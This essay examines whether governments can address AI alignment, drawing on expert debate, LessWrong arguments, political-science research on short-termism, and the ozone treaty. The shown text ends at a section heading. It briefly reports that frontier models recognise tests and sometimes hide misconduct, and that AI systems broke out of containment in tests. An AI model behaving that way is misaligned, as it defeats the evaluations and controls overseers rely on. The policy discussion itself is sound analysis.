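# Can governments solve large abstract technology problems such as AI alignment? The historical record and the limits of civic participation

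## The claim that governments cannot solve problems like AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. People who take the problem seriously disagree about what governments can do about it. Some hold that democratic states handle distant, abstract and poorly specified problems badly, and that early state action on alignment would probably make things worse. Others think the main thing missing in 2026 is a government willing to act. Much of the disagreement is older than AI and concerns what officials can judge and how states have dealt with dangerous technologies in the past.

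### Why alignment is hard to specify

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, describes technical alignment as making an AI system act in the service of its operators' goals. The way companies build these systems makes this difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person. Nobody chooses what the individual numbers do, so engineers cannot write the intended goal into a line of code or check later whether it is still there.

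That leaves behaviour as the main evidence, but a model that does well in a test may be aligned or may have recognised the test. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, notes that the latest models can usually tell when someone is testing them and sometimes try to hide misconduct. He also doubts that engineers can learn alignment by trial and error, because methods that work on a weaker system may fail on one far smarter than humans, and a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

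Other specialists reject much of this. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called the central thesis of Yudkowsky's latest book unproven because it depends on unresolved questions. Casper goes further and thinks it more likely than not that developers are already good enough at alignment for safety. On this view, the remaining danger comes from reckless or malicious people and weak institutions. Casper compares AI to nuclear technology, where reactors and bombs almost always do what their operators want, yet the risk of nuclear war remains. Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that future AI will differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder.

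So two experts disagree about whether any technical problem remains to be solved, let alone how to recognise a solution. A ministry that wanted to follow expert advice would first have to choose between them.

### Three properties that come apart

The complaint that problems like AI alignment are "distant, abstract and hard to specify" combines three properties, and a problem can have any of them without the others.

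Alignment has been a long-horizon problem, in which the burden of acting falls now and most of the benefit comes years later. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) compared work on AI safety to work on climate change in 1900. That comparison is now dated, because by 2026 Yudkowsky could cite AI systems that had broken out of containment during tests.

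Alignment is also abstract, because most people cannot yet see or feel the harm and know of it only through theory or expert argument. This is less of an obstacle where officials accept forecasts as evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World*, the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani points out that public health policy typically relies on observation, while economic policy makes more use of forecasts.

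Another difficulty is the lack of a checkable solution, one that outsiders can test against an agreed standard. Without one, a government has to judge the research itself. An asteroid due to strike in forty years would be remote and invisible to nearly everyone, but astronomers could measure whether a deflection had worked. Asbestos, by contrast, already kills thousands of Americans a year, and the remedy is to stop using it.

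The distinction matters because these problems have different remedies. A distant danger becomes less remote with time, though perhaps too late to help, and accidents and demonstrations can make an abstract danger vivid. But neither gives officials a way to tell an aligned system from one that only looks aligned, and the argument against government involvement depends almost entirely on their inability to do so.

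### The argument for staying out

A sceptic set out the argument in 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. A more hopeful participant had suggested that governments could fund safety research, build aligned AI themselves, pass laws against cutting corners in an AI race, and inspect the makers of powerful systems every year. The sceptic thought none of these measures would work yet.

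1. Governments do sane and useful things only where there is a clear standard, known to everyone, for which things are good and which are bad.
2. Officials cannot supply that standard from their own judgement. They cannot tell which technical research is promising, least of all in a young field whose experts disagree. The sceptic doubted that they could even pick out the promising battery designs for electric cars.
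3. Alignment has no such standard.
4. A legislature that takes fright will act anyway. It will settle on a compromise that rests on a partial grasp of the details, and the result will be more or less random obstacles in the path of the people doing the technical work.

The sceptic concluded that governments can help only after researchers have solved the core of the problem, and that before then they are more likely to do harm. The sceptic gave this reasoning a 60 to 75 percent chance of being right.

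The argument considerably weakens the listed proposals. A law requiring a thorough safety review before a company releases a model is only as useful as the review, and if nobody knows how to conduct one, the law creates only an appearance of safety. Research funding helps if officials can tell real safety work from work merely labelled "AI safety". The sceptic replied that a government could build aligned AI itself only after someone had solved alignment, so that proposal does not help solve it.

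Others have also argued that early action does harm. Freitas-Groff had already suggested that rules might constrain ethical developers and leave the field to worse ones. Governments also find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, so early mistakes tend to last. Commenters on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a later LessWrong essay, agreed that people in AI policy can name easy ways for regulation to backfire, including that governments may prove worse at alignment than companies. It was less clear whether anyone had studied these risks much beyond naming them.

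The sceptic made exceptions for DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the US military and the US intelligence agencies, respectively. Both start many projects and cancel most of them. The sceptic thought that DARPA could make progress on alignment if given clear targets, but this is a limited concession because alignment lacks such targets.

The exception for taxes and bans is more substantial, but it depends on three conditions. First, AI has to advance without any one team getting far ahead, because officials would not know better than that team how to manage what it had made. Second, researchers need a solution that everybody knows to work, because otherwise the law cannot distinguish permitted systems from forbidden ones. Third, that solution has to cost more than cutting corners, because otherwise companies will use it unprompted. If all three conditions hold, unaligned AI would be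 a kind of pollution that a state could tax or outlaw, though countries that refused to join in would profit from their refusal.

Another exception, an extreme one, was a worldwide coalition that could outlaw advanced AI everywhere outside its own project and take its time on that project. The sceptic thought this might be good but was totally implausible.

The hopeful side pointed out that governments commonly get experts to help them allocate research money, so officials need not judge the research themselves. The disagreement between Casper and Byrnes weakens this argument without refuting it, because a funder, unlike a regulator deciding whether to permit a particular system, can back several schools of thought at once.

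Another answer was that telling whether a system is safe should be easier than making an arbitrary system safe, and that a regulator can err on the side of caution. The person who offered this called it mostly an intuition, but much of the argument depends on it. If models behave well because they notice the test, checking that a system is safe may be nearly as hard as building a safe one. A cautious regulator needs less than a full check, though. It can refuse any system that a developer has not shown to be safe, accepting that this will cause delays and sometimes block harmless systems.

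Another answer to the sceptic was that a government has far more resources than a company and can build a slower, safer system even if that system would lose in the market. The sceptic had dismissed a general ban on large AI systems as a non-starter. The reply was that if humanity had good grounds to be 90 percent sure that AI above some size would kill everyone, a ban would be in each country's own interest. Climate change is different because each country gains when the others cut emissions while it does not.

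At least one pessimist of those years has since partly revised their view. They had expected AI to keep looking like business as usual to most people, but developments alarmed many of them and the politics changed. This concession concerns how visible the danger is and does not address the missing standard.

### The argument that political will is missing

By 2026 many people in the field had come to hold nearly the opposite view. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) is a post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, who writes as Charbel-Raphaël. It argues that useful measures already exist but companies do not apply them because nobody forces them to.

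Charbel-Raphaël cites ratings from SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic received the best score, 35 percent, and a company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59 percent. He points to screening of DNA orders, which is meant to stop people from simply buying the materials to make a pathogen. People have recommended screening for years and it is relatively cheap, but it is still not mandatory. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who once expected that solving misalignment would require deep new insights. Shlegeris now thinks that some 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, if companies had the time or willingness to adopt them.

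On this account the cause is ignorance at the top. Charbel-Raphaël sorts policymakers by how far they have got, from having heard that serious people see a large problem up to pushing for safety at some cost to themselves. By his estimate at least a third of those he has met in international forums have not reached the bottom rung. Forty members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and he counts roughly three on the top rung. A search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI found the word "takeover" in one. (That search matched exact words. A looser reading found concerns about loss of control in about 7 percent.)

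To show how much political will might reduce the risk of an AI takeover, the post cites estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt had put that risk at about 45 percent if the world continues roughly as it is, and at 7 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement. He later raised the lower figure to about 19 percent. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the size of the revision suggests that they are only loosely grounded. Charbel-Raphaël also runs an organisation that depends on advocacy, a conflict of interest that he declares near the top of the post.

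This partly answers the sceptic. Charbel-Raphaël grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. The measures he wants enforced deal with current and near-term systems, for which something like a standard exists. The SaferAI figures fit this reading. Willingness alone could close the gap between 35 and 59, because some company already does each of the things involved. The remaining points, from 59 to 100, are for things no company does, and the scores do not measure how many of those anyone knows how to do. He also argues that incident reports and safety tests are worth having even if they prove inadequate, since they are how anyone would find out.

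Charbel-Raphaël is less convincing on the risk that regulation does harm. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objects that acting early locks in the wrong rules and that the US government is too incompetent and self-serving to be trusted with more than light regulation. Charbel-Raphaël replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than adopting bad rules. But that argument holds only if the rules lower the risk. If nobody can tell whether a rule helps or hurts, higher stakes make it worse to adopt a harmful rule as well as to reject a helpful one.

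*Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (Kuperman, 2026) responds to Yudkowsky's call for a global treaty to halt the escalation of AI by asking how such a treaty could come about without a political movement behind it. Kuperman argues that politicians seldom change course unless their seats are at risk. Majorities of Americans have backed legal marijuana since 2013, but federal law still forbids it. More Americans than not have wanted to end the embargo on Cuba since 1999. The United States banned chrysotile, a carcinogenic form of asbestos, only in 2024. Kuperman does not share Yudkowsky's confidence that AI will cause extinction, and explains in a note that the title assumes it for the sake of argument.

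Commenters objected that many groups already lobby and back candidates, and that Kuperman's own plan, a presidential run by the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz, was a long shot. None of the examples is abstract, and each has an obvious remedy, either repealing a law or no longer using a mineral. They show governments failing even where a clear standard exists. This counts against the view that a checkable solution would be enough to make governments act, and it doesn't support the idea that abstraction is what stops them.

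### Four jobs a government might do

Much of this disagreement comes from treating "solving alignment" as a single task. A government might do at least four things, which require very different kinds of competence.

A government might try to solve the problem with its own researchers. They would need to be as good as those at the AI companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this would be very difficult because the companies pay much higher salaries. He said that correcting the imbalance would take a long time, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

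A government might pay others to solve AI alignment. In an earlier essay, *Draft Moskovitz*, Kuperman suggests that the United States could spend 100 billion dollars a year on AI safety research. Providing the money is easier than spending it well, which depends on who chooses the projects and how they find out which ones worked.

A government might enforce a known solution, as states have long done in many fields through inspectors and courts. The sceptic's demand for a clear standard applies most strongly to this kind of work.

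A government might instead buy time by slowing or capping the development of AI until researchers know more. Yudkowsky proposes a treaty to do this. Its signatories would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of datacentres and allow their use only under international supervision. The treaty would have to cover every country, because a superintelligence built in one place would endanger people everywhere. Yudkowsky accepts that the signatories might have to destroy a rogue datacentre by conventional airstrike if diplomacy failed.

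The sceptic's argument applies least to buying time, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what an aligned system looks like. The treaty replaces a quantity that inspectors cannot check with one they can, and the remaining obstacles are political and formidable. The two camps talk past each other partly because the sceptic of 2019 was mostly thinking about judging research and writing safety standards, while many current calls for political will are about measures that are already known, or a pause.

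### When a technological fix works

In *Nature* in 2008, Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson of Columbia University offered three rules for distinguishing problems that suit a technical solution from those that resist one. They compared vaccination with the teaching of reading. Both have attracted a great deal of research, as Hill notes in *Three rules for technological fixes*, but the research on vaccines has produced far better results.

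ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules. First, a good fix contains most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine acts on nearly all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system, whereas the results of a reading method depend on the teacher, the child, the home and the school. Second, people can judge the effects of a good fix by criteria that hardly anyone disputes, so doctors, parents, insurers and regulators can support it without first agreeing on a theory. No method of teaching reading has won that sort of acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson find no compelling evidence of better results even over a century. Third, research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccination had such a core two centuries ago, which came from trial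 and folk wisdom, and the basic science came later.

*The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws a similar contrast between vaccines and face masks. The benefit of a mask is hard to measure because it varies with the mask's material and fit, where people wear it and how close they stand to each other.

Alignment does badly on the first two counts. No existing technique is enough by itself to produce the intended result, as a vaccine is. Even a system that obeyed its operators perfectly would be only as safe as those operators, and Casper makes the same point about nuclear weapons. There is also no undisputed measure of success, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Whether alignment has a technical core is less settled. Developers have methods that make today's models behave tolerably well, and researchers keep improving them, but Byrnes and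 Casper disagree about whether those methods form a core that will carry over to much stronger systems. The history of vaccination offers some comfort, because people had a working method long before they understood it. But they found it by trial and error, which Yudkowsky thinks will not be possible with superintelligence.

When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise treating research on it as a source of basic knowledge and new approaches, and accepting that it can succeed only in the long run and has a real chance of failing. A government could therefore sensibly fund alignment research, as long as it did not count on having the answer by a particular date.

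### Choosing cases from history

The other way to test the claim is to look at what governments have done before, and the first difficulty there is deciding which episodes resemble AI. In 2013 MIRI asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to look into past cases, and published the results as *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. MIRI and Sinick settled on six features of the arrival of AGI that a useful precedent should largely share:

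1. The threat may become serious at a time that is hard to predict.
2. The world may have very little experience with it when that happens.
3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a difficult coordination problem.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

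Few of the historical cases were close parallels to AI alignment. MIRI set climate change aside, mainly because its expected harm is much smaller than that of AGI and falls more on poor countries than on policymakers. Damage from solar storms looked too small for a useful comparison. Eradicating smallpox took global coordination, but people had known the disease for millennia. Of the cases Sinick examined in any depth, the 2008 financial crisis was the closest parallel, and it gave him a modest reason to worry. He looked only briefly at ozone-depleting chemicals, and recombinant DNA was listed for later study.

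MIRI's six criteria have weaknesses. Kuperman would dispute that policymakers have strong incentives, since politicians are better protected from automation than almost anyone and may not believe that their own lives are at stake. More important, all six criteria describe the threat and the people facing it, and none covers whether anyone could tell when the problem had been solved. The sceptic of 2019 bases nearly the whole argument on that point, so a precedent could meet all six criteria without weakening it.

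A comparison relevant to the dispute therefore has to cover some further questions about each case. Who saw the risk, and did they have observations or only a theory? Could outsiders check whether a remedy worked? Who paid for it, and did those people also benefit? What did the public decide, if anyone asked them? Which of the four jobs did the government do? If a state banned a chemical after industry had found a substitute, it enforced a known solution, so its success is weak evidence that a state could find a solution itself.

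Even careful answers will not show how often governments have handled abstract technological risks well, because nobody has a full list of the risks they have faced. MIRI warned that it could not draw confident conclusions from a few cases. The record is also skewed, because people remember the dangers that ended in a treaty or a crash. Risks that an agency dealt with quietly leave little trace, as do those that many experts feared but that never materialized.

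## Why elected governments may neglect distant and abstract risks

Political scientists have a general account of why elected governments put off problems, and they have tested parts of it on elections, opinion surveys and pension laws. They define short-termism as the tendency of a political system to give future costs and benefits less weight than its citizens would on reflection. By this definition, a government is not short-termist if it follows the wishes of citizens who have thought hard about a distant danger and still prefer to spend the money on hospitals, though those citizens may be mistaken.

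Writers disagree about why elected governments may neglect distant and abstract risks. Some blame voters, who reward what they can see. Others blame short terms of office, organised interests that would lose from action now, the fact that future people cannot vote, or officials who do not know enough. Most of the research behind these explanations is about delayed consequences, and much less is about abstract risks.

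### Voters who reward what they can see

A family that receives a government cheque after a flood knows who sent it, but a family kept dry by a levee would credit the government only if it imagined the flood that never happened. If voters reward only relief payments, a president who wants votes has little reason to build levees.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by matching American counties' results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each vote. Relief was mostly payments made after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for ruined crops. Preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. The analysis compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county's usual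 party loyalty or a good year for the national economy could not explain the result.

Increasing disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per resident raised the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. On average, each extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on disaster preparedness over two four-year election cycles cut damage in the following cycle by 0.105 percent. One percent of that spending was $6.7 million, and 0.105 percent of the damage was about $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. A levee keeps preventing damage after that, though it wears out and later savings are worth less today. With interest at 4 percent a year and depreciation at 6 percent, the total savings came to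 about $15 for each dollar spent.

A president who spends $1 million on disaster relief gains about 37 votes but does nothing to reduce the damage from the next disaster. Spending the same amount on preparedness prevents more than $7 million of damage within one election cycle and about $15 million in all, but gains no votes. Actual budgets largely fit these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

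The $15 figure is an average over projects the government chose to fund. Those were probably the most urgent, so the next project on the list would return less. Relief spending also does not always win votes. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the coverage of the botched initial response.

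The word "myopic" in Healy and Malhotra's title is misleading if it suggests impatience. Impatient voters should respond most to money spent just before an election, but spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three years. Presidents also gained no votes from preparedness projects that began and ended within a single term, when nobody else could take the credit. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. The same comparison revealed little about preparedness, because only 0.4 percent of that money went to individuals.

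The best-known evidence for short-termism is mostly about invisible and shared benefits, with little about delay. It is therefore more relevant to an abstract problem like AI alignment than the label "short-termism" suggests.

A disaster can increase public support for prevention, at least for a while. In January 2005 California's water department described the state's weak levees as a "ticking time bomb", but no large programme followed. After Hurricane Katrina, 64 percent of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Support reached 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little directly. The effect did not last in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 percent of voters there called flood protection their main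 concern. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

Visibility can also lead governments to spend too much on prevention. Healy and Malhotra give the example of airport security, which passengers see every time they fly. They think governments may have overspent on it after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### Impatience or distrust

In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tested the effect of delay separately. They asked Americans about a reform of Social Security, the public pension programme, that would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. They randomly assigned each person a version to read. In one, the programme would run into trouble in five years, and in another, in 40.

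Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, report that support was nearly 20 percent higher when the benefit was five years away than when it was more distant. People do value distant benefits less, although the gap was moderate.

People may support a policy less when its benefits come later because they care less about the future, or because they doubt the benefits will arrive. A plan that has to run for 40 years has more time to go wrong, and later politicians have more chances to spend the money on something else. Jacobs and Matthews found that doubt explained much of the effect, and they found little sign of impatience. When they told some respondents that the reform was a simple matter of bookkeeping, the timing of the benefit mattered less. It mattered only to people with little trust in government.

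The evidence on trust is weaker than this summary suggests. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008), an earlier paper based on the first 1,067 respondents, reports that the effect of delay did not depend on trust in government as measured by a standard set of three questions. It depended only on answers to one of the three, which asked whether officials waste taxpayers' money. The difference was largest when respondents had to say whether they would pay for the reform and had read no reassurance. In that group, moving the benefit from five years away to 40 cut willingness to pay by 18 points out of 100 among the distrustful and had no detectable effect on the more trusting. Because this pattern appeared after the researchers had tried several measures, it may be partly due to chance.

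The published article added a second round of interviews, which helps, but later experiments have not always found that trust matters in this way. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* also notes that standard survey methods tend to mix up people's attitude to waiting with their attitude to risk. Doubt is probably the better explanation, though this isn't settled.

If voters are impatient, a government that wants to act early has to hide the cost, postpone it, or take the decision out of their hands, but if they doubt that anyone will deliver, it can try to make its promises harder to break. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) tested some ways of doing this. Support for a higher fuel tax to repair roads was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than when Congress would. Among conservatives,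 naming local government instead of Congress doubled support. Putting the revenue into a separate fund legally reserved for one purpose also raised support, for goals as different as environmental protection and border control.

Handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people. This suggests that creating an agency of independent experts to handle AI would not make taxpayers much more willing to pay, though it may be a good idea for other reasons.

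These experiments isolate delay by removing most of the abstraction. Respondents read a short brief that described the coming shortfall, when it would occur and what would prevent it. Someone asked to pay for work on AI alignment would first have to decide whether the danger was real, and would then have no checkable solution to trust. Doubt would probably matter even more in that case, but a survey about pensions cannot establish this.

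### Elections, interest groups and people not yet born

Short terms give politicians a reason to arrange costs and benefits around the next election. The philosophers John and MacAskill say in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead, and that official estimates of a law's cost seldom extend beyond a decade. Politicians also time painful measures carefully. When Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan cut public pensions, both scheduled the deepest cuts to start more than a decade after the law passed.

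But Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, notes that democracies vary substantially in how willing they are to invest in long-term goods. The electoral cycle alone can't explain this variation, because all democracies hold regular elections. The disaster study also counts against a simple version of the theory. If the timing of elections were the main obstacle, presidents should benefit from preparedness work they finish before the next vote, but they don't. John and MacAskill themselves list longer terms of office among the ideas that need more research.

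Organised interests are a different sort of obstacle, because many of them look further ahead than voters do. A trade union or an employers' federation expects to exist in thirty years and can afford to employ people who study pension forecasts. Jacobs argues in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) that when such groups foresee a shortfall, they generally prefer trying to make somebody else pay over accepting a cost now to prevent it, if the political system gives them the chance.

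Jacobs's evidence comes from pensions, where everyone knows roughly who will gain and who will lose. The imbalance is probably worse for abstract risks. A company can work out what a new safety rule will cost it, but the people the rule might protect cannot tell what harm they have been spared, or whether they were ever in danger.

Future people have no vote, though John and MacAskill expect them to outnumber everyone alive today by thousands or millions to one. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) quotes the Japanese politician Yoshihiko Noda, who told the United Nations in 2012 that parliamentary democracy does not guarantee them representation.

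This explanation cannot account for the neglect of floods and earthquakes that will hurt people who already vote. Jacobs and Matthews also found little evidence that their respondents rejected the slower reform because they expected to die before its benefits arrived. Neglect of people in the distant future counts as short-termism, as defined above, only if living citizens would on reflection want their government to do more for those people. If they would not, then objecting to the neglect means criticizing the citizens on moral grounds as well as the government.

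Boston sets a more modest standard that avoids most of this. He suggests that a government fails when it does not prevent a future harm that is clearly foreseeable, serious, and avoidable at a cost it can easily afford. Few people would object to applying this standard to a levee, but it can't be used to judge governments on AI alignment because experts disagree about whether the harm is foreseeable.

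### What officials do not know

John and MacAskill distinguish two reasons officials may neglect a risk: they have too little information about it, or they misjudge it. It is reasonable for officials to give less weight to an outcome they cannot predict, and better information would reduce the need to do so. But people also respond more strongly to a vivid danger than to a statistical trend, overrate their ability to control events, and assume that the next problem will resemble the last one. John and MacAskill suggest that governments may have made this last mistake in early 2020, by treating the new coronavirus as another SARS instead of basing their response on its actual rate of spread and death rate.

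Many familiar government failures involved risks that officials understood. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, everybody involved knew what a hurricane could do to New Orleans. The federal government set out to strengthen the city's defences by 1978, but the completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina struck before the work was finished.

This explanation fits abstract risks better, where the relevant facts are disputed or do not exist yet. John and MacAskill want governments to collect better information, but that alone would not provide the clear standard that the LessWrong sceptic said in 2019 was missing from alignment.

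### When democracies have paid now for later benefits

Elected governments do sometimes impose costs today for the sake of benefits decades away. Jacobs studied about a century of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to find out when. As Boston summarises the argument, such investments are most likely under three conditions:

1. The government is fairly safe from defeat at the next election, or something shields the decision from party competition.
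2. Political leaders broadly agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits and that it is unlikely to fail.
3. Well-organised groups find the investment acceptable, given the other options open to them.

Social Security is one example. Reforms in 1977 and 1983 raised taxes and trimmed benefits so that the programme could build a surplus for later retirements. Reagan limited the electoral risk by delaying the deepest cuts until long after he would leave office. The benefits were fairly predictable because most people who would retire around 2020 were already adults, so actuaries could count them. The programme relied on its own payroll tax and received no subsidy from the general budget, so workers and pensioners could not easily shift the cost to other taxpayers. In 2007 its trustees expected the fund to last until 2041.

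Even this was not purely foresight. In 1983 the programme was within months of being unable to pay full pensions on time, and that deadline surely pushed Congress to act.

Jacobs's second condition, that leaders expect a policy to work, is the hardest to meet for AI alignment. Even leaders with a safe majority and no hostile lobbies cannot check an alignment plan the way they can check the arithmetic of a pension reform.

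### Whether autocracies do better

Frustration with elections leads some people to admire autocrats, who they believe can impose burdens now without worrying about the next vote. Lee Kuan Yew's long rule of Singapore is the usual example.

Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, answer "probably not". They used data by decade on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019 and combined six indicators into a measure of what they call long-term benevolence. Three indicators concern public goods: equal access to good schooling, equal access to health care, and whether public spending serves everyone or favours particular groups. The other three concern how leaders make decisions, for instance whether they give reasons in public and respect counterarguments.

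Democracies scored higher than autocracies in every decade, by more than 0.85 of a standard deviation after adjusting for other differences between countries. A larger share of democracies than of autocracies also exceeded any given score, so the averages do not conceal a group of unusually far-sighted autocracies. Singapore was the only autocracy among the top 20 countries in the 2010s.

Economic growth rates varied almost twice as much among autocracies as among democracies, with some autocratic economies growing very fast and others collapsing. Millemaci and colleagues attribute the successes mainly to the regimes' own interest in growth, because growth can keep a ruler in power.

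The obvious objection is that the index favors democracies, because it rewards leaders who explain themselves and listen to critics, which is close to what many people mean by democracy. Millemaci and colleagues report that most of their results hold with fewer indicators. A bigger limitation here is that none of the six indicators measures preparation for a rare or unseen danger. Good schools pay off slowly, but nobody doubts that they exist. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that autocrats are better at waiting for results, but it does not show how they handle abstract risks. There is some reason to expect them to do worse, since they can lose touch with reliable sources of information, which governments need to deal with such risks.

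### Reforms for future generations

If elections do tilt governments towards the present, one response is to add institutions that give more weight to the future. Simon Caney, a political philosopher, proposed a package of five such measures in 2016. John and MacAskill build on his work and recommend four reforms, three of which they think governments could adopt right away. Boston is wary of any single design, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a remedy has to suit the country and the policy field. He also doubts that the problem has a permanent solution, because each generation faces new versions of it.

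John and MacAskill's most modest proposal, which also owes the most to Caney, is a research institute inside government that reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. It should choose its own topics, and professional associations, rather than politicians, might pick its staff. The United States had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91 percent of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or better, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress abolished it despite this record. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is a more encouraging case. John and MacAskill believe it has made the civil service more alert to unlikely but catastrophic events.

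A research institute does more than the other reforms to make risks less abstract, because it can turn a theoretical danger into a forecast that officials can use, though they may not use it.

John and MacAskill would also require a posterity impact statement for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years, modelled on the environmental impact assessments that many countries require from developers. A bill introduced in the British House of Lords would have made public bodies assess how their proposals affect people over at least 25 years, or explain why they didn't need to. Such a statement forces ministers to put a forecast on record, where opponents can attack it. It helps less when no one can make a credible forecast, and officials may then treat it as a form to fill in.

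John and MacAskill's third proposal is a permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 people, chosen by lottery to speak for future generations. It would advise the government without binding it. Members would not have to fund campaigns or win re-election, which removes the electoral motive for short-termism. No government had created such an assembly when they wrote. They expect its advice to carry almost the authority of the whole public. That may be optimistic, because the prospect of unelected decision-makers did little to reassure the taxpayers in Jacobs and Matthews's experiments, although those decision-makers were officials rather than ordinary citizens.

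Offices with stronger powers have not lasted long. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill conclude that institutions with a veto or similar power are still too partisan to outlast a change of government, and that reformers should begin with bodies that only advise. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had no veto, lasted far longer than either commissioner but also closed after a change in political control.

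For the more distant future, John and MacAskill imagine a second legislative chamber devoted to people not yet born. Its members, again chosen by lottery, would have to approve every law. An independent body would help them set concrete long-term targets, and their pensions would depend on how well the country had met those targets some decades later. John and MacAskill call this speculative. The proposal is an ingenious response to delay, since legislators would have a personal stake in the results of their decisions long after leaving office. It deals less well with abstraction, because someone has to define success in advance, and the threat of a smaller pension would do little to deter a failure that nobody survived.

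## The ozone layer: a treaty on an invisible danger

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that companies began putting into refrigerators in the 1930s and later into spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics. They do not burn and are barely toxic, which made them popular. They also destroy stratospheric ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production and use of CFCs, and every country has since joined.

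The ozone treaty is the best-known evidence that states can act on an invisible danger. In its 2013 survey of precedents, MIRI suggested that the treaty might show policymakers solving a global risk with "surprising swiftness", but added that people disagree about whether they acted promptly. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, and what governments knew changed greatly during that time.

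### A prediction from chemistry

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in *Nature* about what happens to CFCs after people release them. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found traces of one CFC in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. Molina and Rowland looked for a process that would remove such gases from the lower atmosphere and found none. Their argument then went as follows:

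1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with other gases near the ground, so they last for decades and slowly mix upwards into the stratosphere.
2. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own, which frees the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

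The last step leaves the chlorine unchanged and able to react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. NASA still gives much the same explanation, which dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026) summarises.

In 1974 the danger was only a prediction. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and natural variation would have hidden a small one. Because CFCs last so long, most of the damage from a can of hairspray would come decades after its use, and the damage would continue for decades after people stopped using CFCs.

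However, scientists could test the argument one step at a time, by measuring the reaction rates in a laboratory and sending up balloons to look for CFCs and chlorine monoxide. Within about two years they had found both in the stratosphere. These findings left critics with fewer steps to dispute, though they did not show that the ozone was thinning.

### Spray cans and the ban of 1978

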